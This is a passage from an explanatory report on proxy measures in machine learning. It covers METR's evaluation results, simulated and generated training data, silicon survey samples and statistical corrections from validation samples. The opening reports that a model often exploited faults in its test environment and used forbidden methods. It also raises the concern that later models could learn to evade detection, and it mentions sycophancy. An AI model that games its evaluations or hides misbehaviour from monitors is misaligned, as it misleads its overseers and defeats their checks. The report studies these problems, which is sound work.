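In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not obtain a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task had forbidden, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR calls this cheating. The result depends on how one scores these attempts:

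| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model solves three long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, and in the actual evaluation it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

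METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

The rate of detected cheating is also a proxy, because training against a detector can lower that rate without reducing the cheating itself. METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, and it approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on what its written reasoning looks like. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

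### Training requirements as a sample

Developers usually use more than one proxy. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat the proxies used in training as a sample from a larger set of requirements, and ask whether a model that meets the sample also meets the rest.

Each requirement t has a loss between 0 and 1, a set of situations and a threshold τ_t for the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern how closely it follows human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in dangerous situations. If r_t(h) is the average loss of model h on requirement t, the risk over a collection Q of requirements is

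R(h; Q) = average over t in Q of max(0, r_t(h) − τ_t)².

The *mis-alignment gap* is the risk over the whole collection minus the risk over the training requirements:

G(h) = R(h; all requirements) − R(h; training requirements).

Suppose a car's software meets every training requirement but misses 10% of all requirements by 0.3 each. Its gap is 0.1 × 0.3² − 0 = 0.009. Software that does equally badly on the training requirements and on all requirements has a gap of zero, so a small gap indicates good performance only if the training risk is also small.

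Developers can check a finished model by drawing fresh requirements and testing it on fresh examples of each. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that with 120 requirements and 35 examples of each (4,200 examples in total), a model that misses more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

This guarantee holds only if the developers finish the model before they draw the requirements, and draw them independently from the whole collection. If they tested 20 bad models, each with a 5% chance of passing, and released the first that passed, the chance of releasing a bad one would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

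The second result applies when some model can meet every requirement with room to spare and the training method can always come close enough to the best model for any weighting of the requirements. Repeatedly giving more weight to the unmet requirements then produces a combination of models that meets all the ones used in training. The combination may not meet other requirements, and the main question the paper leaves open is how many training requirements are enough to ensure that it does.

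### Whether many proxies are safe enough

One could object that no serious developer relies on a single score, and that an answer that wrongly scores well on one proxy will rarely do so on several different ones. If five checks each miss a fault 30% of the time, independently, all five miss it about 0.2% of the time. Minimum scores also prevent the trade-off in the GPT-4o example. If an answer must score at least 0.8 on the main signal, the flattering answer fails however much users like it.

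The coding audits partly support this reply. The engineers found lenient tests more often than the AI agents did, so using both revealed more than using the agents alone would have. Fresh ratings should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model at each of k stages would add β × d × log k to the true reward under reinforcement learning. With four stages, this would more than double the gain at the original peak. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

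The reply is weaker if the checks miss the same faults. If all five miss the same 10%, adding more checks of the same kind can't bring the miss rate below 10%. Research that Aouad and colleagues cite found that combining several reward models reduced this kind of failure but did not eliminate it. OpenAI had several training signals and several kinds of check in April 2025, but they did not prevent sycophancy.

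Fresh requirements don't solve this if they come from a collection with gaps. If nobody includes a requirement about sycophancy, no number of draws will test for it. Even if such requirements make up 1% of the collection, 120 draws will miss them 30% of the time. A model can also fail all of them and still meet the 5% standard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the chosen collection, which may contain many near-duplicates and still lack important requirements. They suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test.

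Using many proxies is therefore safer than using one, but how much safer depends on whether they fail in different ways, and you can't tell that from how many there are. In the GPT-4o case, the only warning before launch came from expert testers, who had no score to support their concerns. OpenAI has since committed to stopping a launch over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

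## When simulated or generated data replace collected data

Developers can also replace whole training examples, not just the label or the score. *Synthetic data* are examples generated by a simulator or a model rather than collected from the real world. They usually cost less than real examples and can include events that are rare or would be dangerous to stage. But they contain only what the simulator's developers built into it, or what the generating model learned from its training data.

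### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator calculates what happens next from rules such as the laws of motion. Researchers call the difference between its results and reality the *sim-to-real gap*. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) attributes much of this gap to simplification. Simulators may ignore friction, air resistance or sensor delays, and their output often lacks the noise and rare events of real data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes four gaps, which need different remedies.

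| Gap | What differs from reality | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The effects of an action | The simulated drawer lacks the damper that slows a real one | Measure the real response and correct the simulator |
| Observation | What the sensors report | Real depth cameras fail on shiny surfaces | Calibrate the sensors and imitate their noise |
| Distribution | Which situations occur | The robot meets objects that the simulation never included | Simulate or collect more varied situations |
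| Objective | What counts as success | A peg reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture | Redefine success |

The survey uses the drawer to show how engineers can find the cause. Robots in an office kitchen grasp a drawer correctly, but their pulls stall. The engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, where the robot approaches the same way and opens the drawer easily, so the fault is probably in the simulated drawer and not in the cameras or the grasp. The engineers then pull the real drawer with a force sensor and find the damper.

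Small errors can grow when a robot acts on its own. Suppose a robot that imitates demonstrations has a probability ε of making a mistake at each of T steps. If it recovers at once, it makes εT mistakes on average. But a mistake may lead to a situation that no demonstration covered. If everything after the first mistake goes wrong, the expected number of bad steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly εT²/2.

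With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about 5 bad steps instead of 0.1.

### The same experiment, measured and simulated

To measure how much a simulator loses, one needs real and simulated versions of the same experiments. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealPDEBench*, provide them for four kinds of water flow around cylinders and foils, and for a flame. In the water experiments, they filmed small particles by laser light to work out the speed of the flow. They then simulated each experiment with the same settings and trained several kinds of machine-learning model to predict how the flow or flame would develop. All the tests used real measurements, and the main score was

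relative error = size of (prediction − measurement) / size of measurement,

where "size" is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Models trained on real measurements had a relative error 9.39% to 78.91% lower than the same models trained on simulations.

The accuracy lost by training on simulated data depends on the model as well as the simulator. For the flow around a foil, switching from simulated to real training data reduced one model's error only from 0.0490 to 0.0444, but reduced the error of U-Net, a common image-processing network, from 0.0745 to 0.0159. The flame was harder to predict. U-Net's error was 0.73 after training on simulated flames and 0.55 after training on real ones.

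Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to numerical errors and simplified physics in the simulations, instrument noise in the measurements, and quantities that the simulator calculates but the instruments can't measure. They added noise to the simulated data and hid the unmeasured quantities at random during training, but a large gap remained. Some of it may arise because the test data came from the same instruments as the real training data, so a model trained on real data could learn the instruments' systematic errors as well as the physics.

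Simulations were more useful for pretraining. Training models on simulations first and then on measurements reduced the average error from 0.111 to 0.100 for the plain cylinder and from 0.026 to 0.021 for the foil, compared with training on measurements alone. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, though a few models got slightly worse. It probably helped that the simulations covered the settings of the test experiments, which the real training data did not.

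### Simulated demonstrations for robots

Robot developers now often mix simulated and collected data. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, trained a robot to pick objects from a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour. With 100 human demonstrations, it succeeded in 52% of 50 trials. Adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations raised the success rate to 86%.

The success rate depended on the quality of the simulation. It was only 58% with a roughly calibrated simulator and motions from a planning program. Matching the simulator to the real cameras, objects and controls added 18 percentage points on average, and adapting the motions from human demonstrations added 10.

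The researchers had discarded failed human attempts, so the real data contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. Simulation probably also filled this gap. In one trial, a robot trained on both kinds of data missed an object, then accelerated backwards along the belt and caught it, a motion typical of the simulated demonstrations.

The tests favoured the simulated data somewhat, because 26 of the 50 trials used lighting, belt speeds or objects that appeared in the simulation but not in the human demonstrations. The study also covers only one task, and Liu and colleagues warn that many of the smaller differences in its results could be due to chance.

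Other results vary with the task and the simulator. *Physical AI* cites a study of pushing objects in which simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. Accurate physics mattered more than realistic images. The best models in that study could tell simulated inputs from real ones, which may have helped them apply the right dynamics to each. (With merged hospital data, the same ability led to shortcuts.)

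In *DreamFAR* (2026), adding 75 simulated demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled a robot's score, to 63%, but the experiment had only ten trials per condition and did not test 150 real demonstrations. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) reports that adding more simulated data improved most models, though one model never succeeded at two of the four tasks with any mixture. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 55% of trials on one task, a lower rate than a version trained only on 800 simulated demonstrations. The paper suggests that remaining differences between the real and simulated images may be the cause.

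According to *Physical AI*, simulated data work best where the outcome depends mainly on geometry, as in grasping. A model trained only on the 630,000 simulated demonstrations in the InternData-A1 collection performed as well as π0, which was trained mostly on real robot data. On four tasks with closely matched simulations, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones. That ratio may not hold for tasks such as inserting a tight plug, where success depends on contact forces that simulators only approximate.

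### Models trained on other models' output

A language model can write training text for the next one. The risk is *model collapse*, in which the data lose more of their original variety with each generation of models.

The simplest case is a normal distribution. Take 100 measurements, estimate their mean and variance by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new points from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The estimated variance is on average 1% too small, because the points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After n generations, the expected variance is therefore

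0.99ⁿ × original variance,

which is 37% of the original after 100 generations. A typical run does even worse and keeps only about 13%, because a few runs with unusually large variances raise the average.

Rare items can disappear completely. If 1% of texts mention a certain village, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. A model that reproduces the frequencies in such a sample will never mention the village, and neither will any model trained only on its output.

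Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to the problem in a 2023 preprint, and a later version appeared in the journal *Nature* in July 2024. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises the effect as a loss of performance in each round of training until the model is useless. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to the preprint in April 2024, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers can avoid this by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. The normal distribution confirms that this makes a large difference:

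| Data used for each new fit | Expected variance after 100 fits |
|---|---|
| 100 points from the previous fit | 37% |
| 99 points from the previous fit and 1 new measurement | 68% |
| 90 points from the previous fit and 10 new measurements | 95% |
| The original 100 measurements and 100 points from every earlier fit | 98% |

In the last row, fit number t multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100t²) instead of 0.99. The newest batch is only 1/t of the collection, so it moves the mean 1/t as much, and the loss of variance is proportional to the square of that movement. Even after infinitely many fits, 98.4% of the expected variance would remain.

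By 2026 researchers broadly agreed about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if developers train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. Researchers still disagree about mixtures. *Context Collapse* (2026) accepts that careful accumulation prevents catastrophe, but cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow.

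Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses the word when a model's error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. In the last row of the table, the final fit uses 10,000 points, of which 100 are real. Its estimate of the mean has an expected squared error of 1.6% of the original variance, compared with 1% for the original 100 points alone and 0.01% for 10,000 real measurements. The spread has survived, so in one sense the model hasn't collapsed, but the 9,900 generated points made the estimate slightly worse, when the same number of real ones would have made it far better. These calculations don't show how much generated text harms a present-day language model, since developers also filter that text and combine it with many other sources.

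### How much of the web is machine-written

Developers who train on web pages inevitably take in generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of it there is, using 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had collected since 2019. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

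Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reported a much lower figure. In a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, one in ten had signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Both studies used an open detector from the company Pangram. Pew counted the pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector and corrected for errors.

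The share flagged depends on both missed cases and false alarms, as with the doctors' pneumonia diagnoses in the first section. With no false alarms, Pew's 10% would fit a true share of 32.8% if the detector caught only about 30% of the pages. This is possible if Pew set a high threshold and many pages had only light editing, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Visokay and colleagues may also have overcorrected. Their estimates for 2019, when hardly anyone used such tools, range from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on how central a site is to the web. Their interval for the 24%, from 22.9% to 24.4%, is therefore probably too narrow.

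Some published figures are higher because they cover only new pages. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35% of pages in the July crawl dated after ChatGPT's release. These figures don't measure the share of generated text in a training corpus, which also depends on how developers filter the crawl. A filter that favours well-connected sites would let through less generated text, since its share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central.

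### Where generated data help

Generated examples can be useful if they add information that the original data lacked. *Physical AI* describes MimicGen, a program that cuts human demonstrations into segments, adapts them to new object positions and keeps the results that succeed in a physics simulator. It turned about 200 demonstrations into more than 50,000, and robots trained on the generated demonstrations did about as well as robots trained on additional human ones. The simulator added information about which adapted motions work. But MimicGen only recombines the strategies in the original demonstrations, and it discards failures, so its data contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

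A program that draws an artificial image sets the position of every object in it, so the labels are exact. Liu and David cite a study in which object detectors trained on artificial images with random lighting, textures and positions did better than detectors trained on real data alone. They also cite work that used a driving simulator to produce labelled pictures of objects that are rare in street photographs, such as fire hydrants.

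Video models can extend this to actions. In the DreamGen project, which *Physical AI* also reports, researchers started with demonstrations of a single pick-and-place task and had a video model generate clips of a humanoid doing other things. A second model inferred the robot's actions from the clips. A humanoid trained on this data learned 22 new behaviours. But the survey warns that a video model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to predict that every action will succeed.

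Tice and colleagues had a model write documents about well-behaved AI systems. Training on these documents substantially changed a later model's choices, because such examples were rare in the original corpus. Checking generated data can also add information. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes generating new instructions, having a stronger system provide verified answers, and training each new model from the same starting point on all the verified data accumulated so far.

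### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers give a language model a person's age, sex, education and other details, and have it answer a survey as that person. They call the result a *silicon sample*. It is much cheaper than interviewing people, but it easily loses the differences between individuals.

Let Y be a person's answer and X the profile in the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

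People's answers vary both between profiles and among people with the same profile. Suppose the profile explains 20% of the variance in each of two answers, in the same way for both, and the remaining variation in one answer is unrelated to that in the other. Among real people, the two answers then have a correlation of 0.2. If a model gives everyone the average answer for their profile, the averages are exactly right, but the variance falls to 20% of its true value and the correlation rises to 1. Language models don't do exactly this, but their answers often vary too little and correlate too strongly.

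*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used preregistered tests to compare simulated respondents' predictions for 22 questions with people's later answers. The simulated respondents ranked the questions well by average answer, with a correlation of 0.71 between the predicted and actual order, but the averages for individual questions could be far off. For instance, simulated respondents reported walking a few times a week, while real ones reported walking a few times a month. The correlation for ranking questions by the spread of their answers was only 0.31, which could be due to chance, and simulated respondents agreed with each other much more than people did. Further training on an earlier round of the survey corrected the ranking by spread, but the spread itself was still too small.

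Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave language models some of a person's answers to a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict the answers to other questions. They were right 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a conventional statistical model trained on the same population. Like the language models, the conventional model produced too little variance, as the formula implies for any method that returns its best guess. The language models' accuracy ranged from 67% for partisan attitudes to 23% for sovereignty, so accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

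A simulated sample can match the real distribution of answers to each question but combine those answers in ways that real respondents do not. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. If half of the simulated respondents answer yes only to the first question and the other half answer yes only to the second, each question still gets 50% yes, but no simulated respondent matches a real one. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore measured how far each real respondent's answers were from those of the most similar simulated respondent. On two American surveys, all six language models they tested missed some real respondents. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the real distribution for that question.

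This measure favours the independent draws, since it penalises missing combinations of answers but not combinations that nobody has. Both that program and a stronger statistical model, which beat the language models in every setting, also used the real survey answers. Researchers who turn to simulated respondents may not have those answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can reproduce the associations between survey answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites one study in which models predicted the associations between pairs of attitudes fairly well for the population as a whole. In another, neither detailed personas nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. The paper also reports earlier findings that simulated samples make members of a group too similar or turn them into caricatures.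 Models are better at estimating how a group's answers are distributed than at playing its members one by one, so a researcher interested in a subgroup may get better results by asking the model for the distribution directly.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) proposes a method for simulating whole questionnaires but warns that the results may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. Filling gaps in a real survey looks more promising. In *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects*, Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models estimate facts about Chinese workers from their other survey answers. The estimated working hours reproduced the finding from the real data that people who work longer hours are less satisfied with their jobs, both between and within occupations. The estimates were worse when the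 models received only occupation and basic demographic details.

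## How a small set of true measurements corrects a proxy

Suppose that 2% of the articles in an archive report a strike. A classifier recognises 95% of these articles and correctly rejects 95% of the others. It will report strikes in

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.8%

of the archive, more than three times the true share. Articles without a strike are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber all the real reports.

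Anyone who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation. With s again as the share of real cases that the classifier catches and a as the share of other cases that it wrongly flags,

true share = (reported share − a) / (s − a),

which here gives (6.8% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 2%. The answer depends heavily on a. Someone who took it to be 4% instead of 5% would get 3.1%.

To find the error rates, researchers need a *validation sample*, a small set of cases with both the proxy value Y and the true value Y*. Economists and political scientists have done much of the recent work on such samples, because they now use language models to label far more documents than people could read.

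### When a label enters a regression

Researchers usually want to relate a classifier's labels to another variable, for example to test whether remote jobs pay more. If they treat the labels as true, the confidence interval has about the right width but is centred on the wrong value, as Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*. In 2025 the same group showed that even error rates below 1% can cause substantial bias, according to Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*.

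An invented example shows how. Suppose 3% of job advertisements offer remote work. A classifier wrongly flags 0.9% of all advertisements and misses another 0.9%, so it is right about 98.2% of them. But it flags only 3% of the advertisements, and 30% of those are not remote. If the errors have nothing to do with pay,

measured pay gap = (u − v) × true pay gap,

where u is the share of remote jobs among the flagged advertisements and v the share among the rest. Here u is 0.70 and v is 0.009, which makes the measured gap 31% too small. More advertisements would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong gap.

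The errors of a yes-or-no label always depend on the true value, unlike those of an unbiased ruler. (Even a ruler's errors flatten the regression slope if height is the explanatory variable.) If the truth is 1, the only possible error is −1, and if the truth is 0, it is +1. If a label catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share a of the others, its average error is −(1 − s) among real cases and +a among the rest. The errors of any imperfect label therefore correlate negatively with the truth. They can still cancel in a simple count if misses and false alarms are equal in number. For example, the job classifier gets the share of remote work exactly right, at 3%, but gets the pay gap wrong.

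Errors that depend on the outcome can bias an estimate more than random errors do. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter language model label 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not. Its false-positive rate was below 1% in every group of similar postings, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It usually caught remote work mentioned at the top of a short posting but overlooked a single mention in a long one. Long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs, and within the same group the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than those it caught. The model's labels gave an estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs of about 9%, compared with 15% after correction. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, two thirds of the bias disappeared.

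A common check is to read some of the flagged postings and count how many were flagged correctly. This would have made the labels look excellent, because all the misses were among the unflagged postings, which nobody would have read.

Highly accurate labels can still produce misleading confidence intervals. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Results also depend on the choice of model and prompt. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) cites a study that repeated annotation tasks from 21 publications and found that a few rewordings of the prompt could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant.

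### Adding back the average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, corrects an average without a model of the errors:

estimate = average of Y over all cases + average of (Y* − Y) over the validation sample.

The average of the predictions is wrong by their average error, so we estimate that error from the validation sample and subtract it. This correction works no matter how bad the predictions are. Dell and Rambachan trace it to much older research on missing data, where Y* is the missing value and Y is a guess at it.

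Suppose a language model labels 30% of 100,000 documents as complaints. Experts read 500 of the documents, chosen at random, and find that the true values average 6 percentage points below the model's predictions for those documents. The corrected estimate is then 24%. If the differences between the true and predicted values have a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.4 / √500, or 3.5 percentage points. The 100,000 predictions add almost nothing to this margin.

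But the predictions barely helped either. The 500 expert labels alone would have given a margin of 3.7 points. A standard deviation of 0.4 means that the model was wrong about 16% of the documents, and much of what the predictions contributed was noise. In a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, a weight w limits their influence:

estimate = average of Y* in the validation sample + w × (average of Y over all cases − average of Y in the validation sample).

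With w = 1 this is the original formula, and with w = 0 it ignores the predictions. The table compares the margins of error for this model and for a better one that is wrong on 7% of the documents but has the same average error of 6 points.

| 95% margin of error (percentage points) | Wrong about 16% | Wrong about 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 expert labels alone | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| With predictions, w = 1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
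| With predictions, best w (0.55 and 0.78) | 3.0 | 2.1 |

When the predictions are given the best weight and documents far outnumber checks, n checks combined with the predictions are about as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) checks alone, where ρ is the correlation between Y and Y*. For the weaker model, 500 checks become as informative as about 770. Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the predictions are reasonably accurate.

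### Which cases to check

The formula assumes that the checked cases are a random sample. Researchers who study a rare topic often check only documents that contain certain keywords, and a model's errors may well depend on the same words. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 documents contain the word "complaint", and the model's labels are 18 points too high for these and 3 points too high for the rest, or 6 points overall. Experts who read only documents with the keyword would subtract 18 points and arrive at 12%, half the true figure, and the margin of error would not reflect this mistake.

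Documents don't need an equal chance of being checked, as long as each one's chance is known and above zero. If experts read 250 of the 20,000 documents with the keyword and 250 of the 80,000 without it, each document they read represents 80 documents in the first group or 320 in the second. The weighted correction is (20,000 × 18 + 80,000 × 3) / 100,000, or 6 points again. Without the weights, it would be 10.5 points.

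Unequal sampling can also make the checks more useful. Farahat's model made about 300 false alarms and 2,600 misses when measured against what employers had entered in the remote-work field. A random sample of 500 postings would contain about 36 of the misses, too few to show how they vary with industry and pay. Farahat therefore sampled flagged and unflagged postings separately within each group, and read the most postings where misses were likely.

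The checks themselves have to be right. In that study, 86% of the apparent false alarms were remote jobs according to their text, so the mistake was in the employers' field. The results may also depend on who reads the documents and what they can see. When a reader could see the salary, judgements about remote work varied with pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden, though Farahat calls this suggestive rather than conclusive.

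Sometimes the only validation sample comes from another region or period. Suppose researchers tested the strike classifier on the first archive, where 2% of articles report a strike, and it now flags 14% of a second archive. Dell and Rambachan distinguish two assumptions that could fill the gap:

- If the error rates are the same in both archives, the true share is (14% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 10%.
- If a flag means the same in both archives, then 28% of the flagged articles and 0.1% of the others report a strike, as in the first archive. The true share is 4%.

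Equal error rates are more plausible when the event itself produces the signal, as burning crops produce the smoke that a satellite detects. The other assumption suits a score built to forecast the outcome, such as an estimate of poverty from phone records. Accuracy figures from the first archive are not enough to determine which assumption holds.

### Correcting a regression

A regression needs more than a corrected average, because the errors may differ between the groups it compares. Egami and colleagues call their solution *design-based supervised learning*. It has four steps:

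1. Experts label some of the documents. The researchers choose the probability π that each document is in this sample.
2. A program learns to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other information. The prediction g for each document comes from a version trained on other documents.
3. A document without an expert label gets the value g. A document with one gets g + (Y* − g) / π.
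4. The researchers run the regression on these values as if they were the true outcomes.

If a document has a predicted value g = 0.8, a true value of 0 and a 5% chance of an expert label, its corrected value is 0.8 − 0.8/0.05 = −15.2 when an expert labels it and 0.8 otherwise. Both values are far from the truth, but their average over the possible samples is 0.05 × (−15.2) + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0. For the same reason, the regression estimates are right on average even if the predictions are poor.

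Egami and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets. In 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was, using 100 expert labels and an open language model, Flan-UL2. The table shows three of these, with the typical (root mean squared) error in percentage points.

| | Misinformation | Emotion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's accuracy | 78% | 70% | 57% |
| Error with the model's labels alone | 9.2 | 2.9 | 34.9 |
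| Error with expert labels alone | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Error with design-based supervised learning | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 95% intervals containing the truth, model's labels alone | 1% | 67% | 0% |
| The same, design-based supervised learning | 96% | 94% | 95% |

For emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, because their bias was small and an estimate from 500 labels varies less than one from 100. But their confidence intervals were too narrow, and without expert labels nobody could have known that the bias was small. In the remaining test, a regression on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, the method's typical error was 14% lower than with expert labels alone, and 31% lower when GPT-3 was given five examples of the task. These models are old, and more accurate ones should reduce the error further.

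The method requires the true label and the regression's other variables for the same documents, and these are not always available together. For example, a program that guesses ethnicity from names can be tested on a voter register, but the register doesn't list donations to charity. Battaglia and colleagues need only the error rates from such a separate sample, which can be much smaller than the main dataset. When they applied their correction to remote work and pay by occupation, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals. Their correction assumes that the errors are almost unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome. The LinkedIn labels violate this assumption because the missed jobs were better paid.

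### Several imperfect labels and no true ones

If expert labels are unavailable, researchers may have to rely on several flawed ones. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, August 2026) proposed a method that needs at least three labels per document, for instance from three language models.

Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of positive cases, and s and a for each of the three labels. The pattern shares determine all seven unknowns if each label carries some information, the labels err independently of each other given the true answer, and at least one label is known to be better than chance.

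With the error rates in hand, each label L becomes

(L − a) / (s − a).

For s = 0.9 and a = 0.1, a yes counts as 1.125 and a no as −0.125. A real case then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and any other case averages 0. Egami and Shin combine products of these values from different labels, so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates have little effect on the result.

The method depends on the models making independent mistakes. If three models made the same mistakes on the same documents, they would always agree, and their output would look just like that of three perfect models. Dell and Rambachan expect shared mistakes because leading language models have similar designs, learn from overlapping text and are trained in similar ways on human feedback, and some learn directly from another model's output. Tests confirm that the models tend to err on the same items, and that more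 capable models make more similar mistakes.

Egami and Shin therefore require independence only among documents that are alike in other recorded respects, such as length, style and difficulty. They also recommend models from different families, varied prompts, and human annotators who can't see the other labels. Researchers can allow for shared errors within a family by treating its models as one group, but they still need three independent groups. Three labels give seven numbers for seven unknowns, so the data cannot contradict the assumption. Four labels give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six checks. Passing them does not prove independence, because labels may share errors that the checks miss.

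In a simulation with independent errors, based on 12,973 political advertisements, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on a majority vote of the same three labels contained it only 2% of the time, and those based on a majority vote of 15 labels only 54%.

A test on real labels was less favourable. It used 1,412 online complaints in China to study whether officials were less likely to pass a complaint upwards if it accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing. The intervals contained the benchmark from expert labels 86% of the time, compared with 98% for design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels and between 15% and 57% for each of the three language models' labels used alone. Two of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, belong to the same family, so shared errors may explain part of the shortfall. Researchers who doubt the independence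 assumption can have experts label a small random sample and use the combined labels as the predictions in design-based supervised learning, which remains valid whether or not the assumption holds.

### From estimates to training

Correcting an average does not correct a model. Developers who learn that 24% of the documents are complaints, not 30%, still don't know which labels are wrong. They could lower all of the model's probabilities to match the new average, but its ranking of the documents would stay the same.

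Training requires a corrected loss, and the formula for averages supplies one:

corrected loss = average loss on the proxy labels over all cases + average of (loss on the true label − loss on the proxy label) over the validation sample.

For any fixed model and a random validation sample, this loss equals, on average, the loss on true labels. Design-based supervised learning already uses it for logistic regression, which minimises the logarithmic loss. The equations that Egami and colleagues solve are the derivative of that loss with the corrected values in place of the labels. The error-rate correction can also be applied to the loss. With s = 0.9 and a = 0.1, a case labelled yes contributes 1.125 times the loss for yes minus 0.125 times the loss for no. The tests on congressional bills and political advertisements both fitted logistic regressions in this way, so they are evidence that such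 losses work for small models.

Neither study trained a neural network with a corrected loss, and the formula suggests that doing so could go wrong. For the document with the value −15.2, the corrected loss falls without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. A regression with three inputs can't keep lowering its loss this way, because changing its answer for one document changes its answers for thousands of others. A large network can memorise the few hundred checked documents and keep lowering its loss on them without improving on the rest. Developers would need to limit the correction or stop training early, and would need more true labels to check whether the result was better.

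Experts could also re-judge a random sample of the answer pairs used to train a reward model and correct its loss in the same way. But optimising against the reward model produces answers unlike those in the sample, so the experts would have to keep checking new ones during training.

### What no correction can do

A validation sample moves a proxy towards whatever the checkers measured, so rechecking hospital bills will not make a model of costs predict patients' need for care. Dell and Rambachan take the definition of the concept as given, and their corrections require that somebody has already applied it to some real cases. If nobody has measured need in even a few patients, there is no Y* to put in the formula. The discriminant-validity test can at most suggest that a score predicts the wrong thing. Labels with unknown errors can't replace the missing measurements either, without assumptions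 about those errors.

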